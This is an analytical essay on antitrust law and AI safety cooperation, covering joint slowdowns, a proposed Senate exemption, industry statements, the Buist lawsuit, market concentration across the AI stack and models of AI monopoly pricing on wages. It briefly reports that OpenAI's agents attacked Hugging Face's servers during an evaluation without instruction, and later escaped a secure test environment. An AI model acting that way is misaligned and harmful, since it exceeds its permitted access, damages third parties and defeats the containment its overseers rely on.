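Vipra and Korinek recognised the trade-off in 2023. Rivalry may push developers to release models too soon. A dominant developer, or several acting together, could be more careful but might choose not to be, and would gain power. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to set safety standards for the most capable models, because a developer with few competitors would lose little business by neglecting safety.

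Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to release it now or test it for another three months. Their profits, in billions of invented dollars, depend on what both of them do:

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| A releases now | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing now, and B is in the same position. Both therefore release and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers who believed that a slowdown might be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. An enforceable agreement to test would solve the problem.

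The same table describes a price-fixing cartel. If "test" becomes "keep the price high" and "release now" becomes "cut the price", the two companies again earn more by agreeing. Customers gain from a safer model and lose from a higher price, but the companies' profits don't show which kind of agreement they have made. A joint delay could be both a safety agreement and a cartel, because it saves the companies money. In the earlier cost example, two developers each spent $12 billion a year on training. If they agreed to train a new model only every second year, each would save an average of $6 billion a year, even if neither cared about safety.

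### Three agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act

Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that AI companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them. How far that fear is justified depends on what the companies agree to do.

Sharing information about threats is the form of co-operation with the least legal risk. Suppose Anthropic finds a group of accounts sending its model millions of questions to train a copy, a practice called distillation, and warns OpenAI. The warning doesn't limit what either company sells, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes some sharing of this kind as presumably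 lawful already. Companies are still nervous about it. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

The risk grows if companies also exchange prices, costs or release dates, which they could use to avoid competing. Joint action against distillation has a downside for customers too. Goldstein and Salib expect cheap imitators to keep AI affordable, and distillation helps some imitators keep up. Stopping distillation could keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, but it could also protect the leading companies' profits.

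Shared safety tests are usually lawful as well, unless established companies use them to keep others out. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had used tests that were not objective in refusing to approve its gas burner, and that utilities in the association would not supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. AI companies would run a similar risk if they and the cloud providers agreed not to host any model that failed their test, particularly if small developers couldn't afford to take it. A published test designed by independent experts would be much easier to defend, as long as each company could decide for itself how to respond to the result.

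Of the ways AI companies could co-operate on safety, a joint slowdown is the most likely to be illegal. Courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit output, as they do price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could view an agreement to stop developing or releasing models the same way. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

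The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. However, one company's failed test still delays another's work. A direct agreement is the riskiest option. Verification and penalties for cheating would make companies more likely to keep to it, but would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the agreement existed.

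Courts might reject an agreement to slow AI development even under the rule of reason. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that lost in court would owe three times the damages, so companies' lawyers have good reason to advise against trying.

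### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks, or agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

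The risks listed in the bill include distillation or theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security, help with making weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these. Joint safety testing would probably qualify if companies did it solely to assess a listed risk. Job losses are not on the list, so companies that slowed down together to give workers time to adjust would have no protection, although Amodei counts economic disruption among AI's serious risks.

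Customers could still sue, and a company would then have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had any other purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement seemed likely to increase the risks overall. These conditions should discourage sham agreements, but a cautious lawyer might still worry about having to prove what executives intended. A company with European customers would also remain subject to Article 101.

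A Just Security article, written by members of an organisation that gave the bill's sponsors input, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The bill's text gives some reason for doubt. It says the exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or monopolisation, but that limit applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to joint delays. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for its approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. A small developer might learn that the largest companies had agreed to restrict a type of AI it relied on, but never see their stated reasons. The requirement that an agreement's sole purpose be safety could still defeat it, but only after somebody discovered the agreement and went to court.

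Supporters of the bill cite an exemption that Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015. Federal authorities had announced the year before that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies were still unsure. The exemption is a good precedent for the bill's provisions on threat information but a poor one for joint delays, because warning a rival about hackers doesn't keep any product from customers. AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed the bill's introduction as its only action.

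### The statements of 12 September 2026

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation, without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited that incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his reasons for wanting slower progress.

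Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting the training of models.

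Three other leaders replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the response from OpenAI's Sam Altman, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports those from Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

| Company | What its leader endorsed | What he did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower progress, outside evaluators, and common limits for developers in democratic countries | To slow down alone or stop training |
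| OpenAI | The need "to pace the frontier", and outside evaluators with similar access | Any particular speed limit |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay, with details still to work out | Any particular measure |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | The essay in general ("Dario is right") | Any particular measure |

Berkowitz's title suggests more than the four men promised. Only Anthropic and OpenAI made a specific safety commitment, and it was about outside evaluators, not speed. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

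An agreement between these four companies could not easily deliver what Amodei wanted either. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he also warned that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, which Meserole put at four to six months. Unless China slowed down too or the American lead grew, a voluntary pact would reach Amodei's limit long before it had delayed development by a year. He hoped to ease this constraint with export controls and international co-operation, but companies cannot arrange either by themselves.

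### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Courts generally protect such requests even when competitors make them together.

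*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They claim that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the replies accepted it. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

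Musk's praise for an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Lehane's statement is better evidence, because it confirms that three of the companies were working together. But they could have been working on tests or security without agreeing to slow down, and Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI in the remarks that Stan reports. The plaintiffs also need to show that they lost something, perhaps the better models their subscriptions would have given them without a slowdown, and that loss would be hard to measure.

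They use Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If judges accept this reasoning, a company that openly discusses the legal problem could be worse off than one that keeps quiet. The filing is the last reported step in the case, so no judge is known to have ruled on whether the public statements amount to an agreement.

### The White House accord

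On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the findings. The accord left open whether these steps would become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

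The reported steps do not require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Zuckerberg and Huang could therefore sign without endorsing Amodei's essay. The measures raise little antitrust risk because a company can improve its controls without limiting what it sells.

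If the signatories went further and agreed to delay their models, Trump's approval would probably not protect them. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies on trial for propping up prices argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their buying programmes. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. Companies that want reliable protection for a joint slowdown therefore need legislation.

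### The charge that the exemption is a ruse

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose setting rules for how companies conduct safety talks instead, as an interim measure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their proposal separates the need to talk about safety from the request for an exemption. For example, engineers at rival companies can warn each other about a dangerous flaw without their employers agreeing on when to release the next model.

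AI companies have a financial motive for a joint slowdown. It would save them training costs, and it could preserve the leader's advantage if everyone slowed by the same amount. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for slower progress. Karpf (2026) added in a newsletter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also doubted that outside evaluators could do what bank supervisors do, because supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them.

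David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Two weeks later Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. So a company can stop on its own, at least briefly and after an obvious failure. But Sacks's test is unfair to companies that sincerely believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a company would want an agreement because it would expect to lose ground to rivals if it paused for long alone.

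Amodei had answered the charge of self-interest in August, during an argument with Sacks and other critics of regulation. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026), and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. This only partly answers the charge, because a rule can burden every frontier developer and still help the leader if it makes catching up harder.

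Amodei (2026) gave stronger evidence in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on AI that improves itself. As quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he did not want companies that comply with the law to be protected from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

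Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports stricter rules, considers that record mixed. Amodei would have a conflict of interest even if he were completely sincere. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he acknowledges that this works better if Anthropic is ahead. His safety strategy and his shareholders therefore both give him a reason to stay ahead.

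Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption, judging by *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November symposium of unnamed experts chosen by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby. Some thought existing law could already distinguish real safety co-operation from collusion. The most common view was that the authorities should publish guidance or respond quickly when companies ask whether a plan is lawful. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope. The Chamber did not report how many experts gave each answer, so the symposium is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

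Guidance would help with threat sharing and common tests, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. It would do less for a joint slowdown, because even if the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to sue, private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* still could.

One symposium contributor preferred rules set in advance by government, and Felstead considers such legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. The customers and smaller rivals harmed by a slowdown could also argue about its terms in public, which they could not do if the companies negotiated them privately.

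## How concentrated the AI industry is

A pact between a few developers could slow AI down only if customers had almost no other suppliers. Whether other suppliers exist depends on how one defines the market. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and defensible figures for AI developers range from about 490 to more than 5,000.

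### From models to minerals

Akimitsu compared the layers of the AI stack on one scale and found that concentration rises steeply from the models people use to the equipment and materials behind them. The shares and indices below are his, as of July 2026. The last column gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same concentration.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
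|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

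Akimitsu grades each figure by how directly he could observe it. China's share of gallium comes from official American statistics. The cloud figure is a proxy, because he had to use each company's share of cloud revenue, which includes the hosting of ordinary websites, instead of its installed computing capacity. He also squares only the shares of sellers that his sources name, so his values are minimums if those shares are right. For example, TSMC's 90% of advanced packaging gives 8,100, and he adds nothing for the firms that share the other 10%. If one rival had all of that 10%, the index would be 8,200.

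Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI accelerators because he had only the leading firm's share, about 86%. By his own method, that share alone gives an index of roughly 7,400. The omission matters because he concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers, which he says are in foreign or state hands, yet the leading accelerator firm is Nvidia, an American company. American law can also punish foreign suppliers for what they do to American customers. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing the price of memory chips, and to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. Akimitsu's point that no merger review can create a competitor to ASML is stronger.

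The comparison is also inconsistent because most rows of the table count companies, while the gallium row counts China as a single seller, however many Chinese refiners there are. That is reasonable because Beijing licenses gallium exports, but it exaggerates the contrast with models. Frontier models are also highly concentrated when counted by their developers' nationality. Akimitsu's country index for them rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, while the index by developer stayed near 500.

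The 2026 value is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American ones 68, which gives a value of about 4,040, still more than twice the American threshold. Competition between the two countries makes a worldwide monopoly less likely, because an American company that outgrew its domestic rivals would still face Chinese ones. But that protection depends on governments. If the US government barred American businesses from using Chinese models, they could immediately lose many of their cheapest alternatives.

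Akimitsu compared where minerals lie with where companies mine and refine them, to test whether geology or investment explains the concentration. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. For graphite, the concentration index is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing, and every other mineral with the relevant data follows the same pattern. Other countries could therefore build refineries, but a private investor has to expect established producers to cut their prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

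The study includes no concentration index for electricity because the shortage is of grid connections. A typical new American power plant takes about five years to get one, compared with less than two in 2008. This gives companies that already have power for their data centres an advantage over newcomers, which market shares don't measure.

The HHI also treats every company as independent, so Google and Anthropic count as separate sellers of models despite their ties.

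### What the figure for models measures

The index of 1,149 comes from usage shares on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers are probably more willing than most to change models. The shares exclude usage elsewhere, such as by someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone or a bank that buys Claude from Amazon. Akimitsu warns that the data are a snapshot of one platform rather than a census.

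The mix of models on OpenRouter is also unusual. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity and American developers' models for about 33%. Activity is a poor guide to spending when prices differ. If the American models cost ten times as much for the same amount of text, they would account for about five-sixths of spending.

Akimitsu's other figure for developers, about 490 for 2025, is even lower, but it is based on the number of models produced, whether or not anyone uses them. A developer that releases ten obscure models therefore counts as ten times as large as a developer that releases one very popular model.

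Concentration looks very different when measured by revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If these two companies were the whole market, their shares would be 63% and 37%, and the HHI would be about 5,340.

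This is an illustration, and it leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Any market with only two sellers has an HHI of at least 5,000, so most of the figure comes from counting only two companies. Anthropic also includes the full value of sales through partners such as Amazon in its revenue, and OpenAI does not. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that counting partner sales in full had raised one widely reported estimate of OpenAI's revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion a year. If OpenAI's quarterly figure rose by the same 40%, the HHI would fall to about 5,050.

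Adding competitors makes far more difference. With the original revenue figures, other developers would need to sell a combined $19.5 billion or so a quarter, spread across many tiny firms, to bring the index down to 1,800. If a single company made all those sales, the index would be about 3,560. The illustration suggests that the market measured by revenue is probably much more concentrated than OpenRouter's traffic, but far from a monopoly.

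*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper from the University of Maryland's business school, examined the consumer market using worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. ChatGPT had by far the largest share, but when one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another. The paper concludes that the market is not winner-take-all. However, growth can make competition for position harder to see, because every company can gain users until nearly everyone has an assistant.

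Competition authorities often test the boundary of a proposed market by imagining that one company controls every product in it and asking whether that company could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow. A shop that uses AI to sort customers' emails would probably leave an expensive frontier model for a cheap Chinese one. A chip designer might not, and if only three developers offer models that can do its work equally well, it faces a market with an HHI of at least 3,333. Both customers buy general-purpose AI, but a single HHI cannot describe the choices available to each.

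### Changes at the top

The best evidence against a settled monopoly is how often the leader changes. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into one score. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google took the lead the next day with 59 points, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had passed Google for second place.

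A company that falls behind can also catch up. Google shared first place with OpenAI and Anthropic in April, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), but then fell behind. For more than seven months, it released no closed model above its cheaper Flash range. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found on 30 September that Google's next model above that range scored 23 points higher than its predecessor and matched GPT-6 Astra.

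The leading companies changed much less than their order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared first place in April and held the first three places in November. A rotation among three companies is good evidence against a monopoly but weak evidence against an oligopoly. Google's recovery may also show how much a rich parent company helps, since a start-up might have run out of money after seven months behind. The rankings measure quality rather than sales, and when Google took first place in October, only selected users could use the winning model.

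Different tests also produce different winners. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used an Epoch AI index that put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but criticised its software engineering. In Artificial Analysis' October results, five companies each had the best model on at least one of the nine tests. Two of them, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, were outside the top three overall. So some customers have more good choices than a single ranking suggests, and others have fewer.

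### The gap behind the leaders

Open-weight models keep prices down only if they are good enough for the work. On 27 October the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12 because Artificial Analysis had introduced a harder set of tests. The older tests had probably understated the gap, so the new figure is better read as a correction than as a sign that open-weight models suddenly fell further behind.

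The 12-point gap understates the lag for anyone who wants to run a model independently, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights of the best open-weight model on the list, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. On a set of scientific research tasks, the best downloadable model succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But the lag varies widely by task, and Kimi beat every closed model on one of the two coding tests.

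This helps explain how Chinese open-weight models can carry two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic while scoring so far below the leaders, since much of that traffic probably does not need a frontier model. It also means cheap models hold down the price of routine work much more than the price of the hardest work.

Prices show the same split. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, raising the price of output from $20 to $50 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks later, in November, at about 15% of its cost per test task.

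Customers who always wanted the best model were paying more. The leading model in late October cost $10.04 per test task. Its successor at the top, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and cost $26.54 per task, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists as the highest cost of the 73 models it compares. This shows that the leading company does not have to match the cheapest price. It does not prove market power, because Fable 5.2 also produces almost four times as many tokens as the median model, and each token takes computing time.

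Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Similar products can reach the same price through fierce competition or through an oligopoly in which companies follow each other's prices. Competition is the more likely explanation here, since OpenAI had just cut its price by 20% and Google was selling its new models at half price for an unspecified period. Someone who shares Lina Khan's worries about Amazon would ask how long such discounts will last and whether smaller developers can survive them.

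Staying near the frontier of AI is expensive. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, according to Huxiu. Some of that money pays for search and for cloud customers, so the total overstates the cost of developing a model. Still, Alphabet's willingness to run short of cash to keep up suggests that it is under competitive pressure. Few newcomers could raise such sums, however, so the spending that makes competition fierce today may later keep other companies out of the industry.

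### Companies that use AI

A concentrated AI industry could exist alongside healthy competition among the banks, factories and shops that use its products. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) therefore examines AI users and AI developers separately. The OECD found no significant association between adopting older, non-generative AI and having greater market power. It found that generative AI offered opportunities to smaller firms and advantages to firms that already had strong capabilities.

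The findings on developers are less reassuring. Sales tended to be more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. AI-related patenting was associated with faster growth in markups (the gap between a product's price and its cost), particularly in information and communications technology, the sector that produces AI. Start-ups attracted a lot of venture capital, but large established companies often bought them.

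These results are correlations, and a company with high markups can afford more research, so market power may lead to patents instead of the other way around. The results still fit Akimitsu's picture better than they first appear to. There can be many young firms even when ownership is concentrated, and a count of start-ups won't show this if the acquired ones keep their names.

AI's effect on concentration in the industries that use it may change as the technology spreads. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of adoption. From 2010 to 2018, an industry where these advertisements grew by one standard deviation more than elsewhere also saw its HHI rise by about 30% more. From 2019 to 2025, that link almost disappeared.

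They attribute this to the fixed cost of adopting AI. Large firms can afford it first, and they use AI to take sales from smaller ones. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of those sales. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put current American adoption at about 18%, so further adoption should make the industries that use AI less concentrated. But markups rose with AI use in both periods, and in the model they keep rising when better or cheaper AI drives adoption.

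The economic model includes many AI developers, each with a slightly different product, so it cannot predict what would happen to small firms if one developer became dominant and raised its prices. The encouraging result for users depends on the market for AI models staying open, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

The same evidence can support very different forecasts. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures, based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive one. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla and advises the Economic Democracy Fund. The last column of the table below adds observations that would favour each future.

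| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | What happens | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Models become cheap, like medicines whose patents have expired, and applications and distribution become more valuable | Downloadable models catch up with the leaders, and newcomers with modest budgets win large customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Models are a commodity like crude oil, but only very large companies can produce them | Customers switch whenever a rival cuts its price, while the number of frontier developers stays small |
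| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Developers with their own data lead in particular fields | A medical or engineering model from a small developer keeps beating the general ones |
| Big AI | No | High | Each generation needs more computing, data and money, and frontier developers can earn oligopoly profits | The leader keeps its customers at a higher price, and the gap behind it widens |

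Gahntz argues that frontier developers earn enough to justify what investors pay for them only in Big AI. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Investors who paid that price may have been betting on lasting market power, though some may have expected sales to grow so much that even a thin margin would justify it.

As of late 2026, there is some evidence for each scenario. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter usage fits Generic AI, as does the rapid fall in the price of matching slightly older models. The evidence for Specialized Frontiers is weaker. Different models lead in science, coding and office work, but they are general-purpose models from well-funded developers, not specialist models from small companies. The spending needed at the frontier makes either of the capital-heavy scenarios more likely.

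Gahntz treats the four futures as alternatives, but two of them could exist at once. The market for routine work already looks like Generic AI, with many cheap suppliers, while the market for the hardest work has a few expensive ones. So people who call AI fiercely competitive and people who fear an oligopoly may both be right about different parts of the market.

Brent Crude AI may not be stable either. If rival models were interchangeable, a price war could push prices down to the cost of running the models, and no developer would recover what it spent on training. Oil producers avoid this partly because each well's output is limited, so the cheapest producer cannot supply everyone. Scarce chips may protect AI developers in the same way. If chips became plentiful, weaker developers might have to merge or close, and the market would become more concentrated.

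Companies that sell chips and computing do well in all four scenarios, and each scenario carries a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the AI stack. Gahntz's finding agrees with Akimitsu's measurements and holds whichever developer wins. Even in the Generic AI scenario, European businesses, for example, would run cheap models on American cloud services and foreign hardware.

Whether the industry becomes Brent Crude AI or Big AI depends more on how customers behave than on test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra is close behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and costs less per task. If Anthropic's customers leave to save money, frontier models are becoming a commodity. If they keep paying more for a small lead, Anthropic is starting to gain market power.

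## What monopoly pricing of AI would do to wages and prices

A dominant AI company could harm people who never buy anything from it, because its business customers would pass on its prices and some would use its models to replace staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), by Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, and Fiona Scott Morton, of the Stigler Committee, models how these effects combine. They wrote it for a conference whose organisers asked contributors to assume that AI already performed at the level of the world's best minds in almost every field, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The paper therefore explores what a monopoly over very capable AI would do, and does not estimate how likely one is.

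### AI as an imported input

The model describes a small country with two sectors. Firms in one, perhaps banks and insurers, can use AI, which they buy from a foreign seller. Firms in the other, such as care homes and restaurants, cannot use it. Both sectors employ skilled and unskilled workers, and households spend a fixed share of their income on each sector's products. The firms that can use AI sell slightly different products and add the same percentage markup to their costs. New firms enter that sector until profits only just cover fixed costs.

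A firm that adopts AI still needs skilled staff but no longer employs unskilled workers, who have to look for jobs in care homes and restaurants. Their competition for these jobs pushes down the unskilled wage. Skilled workers may gain at first, because firms that adopt AI sell more and need more of them. Money that firms used to pay in wages now leaves the country as fees for AI. No firm has a reason to consider the lower wages or the lost national income when it decides whether to adopt.

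AI pushes workers into jobs such as cutting hair and waiting tables. When a country discovers oil, the boom draws workers out of those jobs, so haircuts and restaurant meals become more expensive. Economists call this Dutch disease.

Athey and Scott Morton think their assumption that the seller is foreign also roughly describes a country whose own AI companies share their profits with few people. The assumption probably fits most countries better than it fits the United States, where some of the profits would reach savers and the Treasury. The main model also leaves out exports, so it doesn't show how the country earns the money to pay for its AI.

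### Double harm

Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions under which AI lowers workers' real wages (what their pay can buy) twice, which they call double harm. Real wages fall first when AI is cheap enough to replace the workers, and again when its seller raises the price. A higher price for a machine would normally help the workers it replaced, because some employers would go back to hiring people.

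Suppose that, before AI, an insurer spends $4 on skilled labour and $10 on unskilled labour for each unit of service. A clerk earns $20 an hour and spends 30% of her income on such services. Every insurer then adopts AI, and she takes a job in a care home at $16 an hour. The other prices she pays stay the same, and insurers change their prices in proportion to their costs.

| Price of AI per unit | Insurer's cost per unit | Change in insurance prices since before AI | What the clerk's hourly wage buys, in pre-AI dollars |
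|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $14 | – | $20.00 |
| $1 | $5 | −64% | $21.79 |
| $4 | $8 | −43% | $18.92 |
| $8 | $12 | −14% | $16.76 |

When AI is priced at $1, the clerk loses her job to it but is still better off than before, because insurance becomes so cheap. At $4 she is worse off than before AI, and an increase to $8 hurts her further. A monopolist that raised the price straight from $1 to $8 would turn her gain into a loss.

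Raising the price of AI from $4 to $8 hurts her because it doesn't bring her old job back. At $8, AI costs insurers no more than clerks at their new, lower wage, so insurers keep using it. If they could replace clerks gradually, a higher price would lead them to rehire some, and wages would recover. Her wage would have to rise by about 13%, to $18.07, to offset the more expensive insurance.

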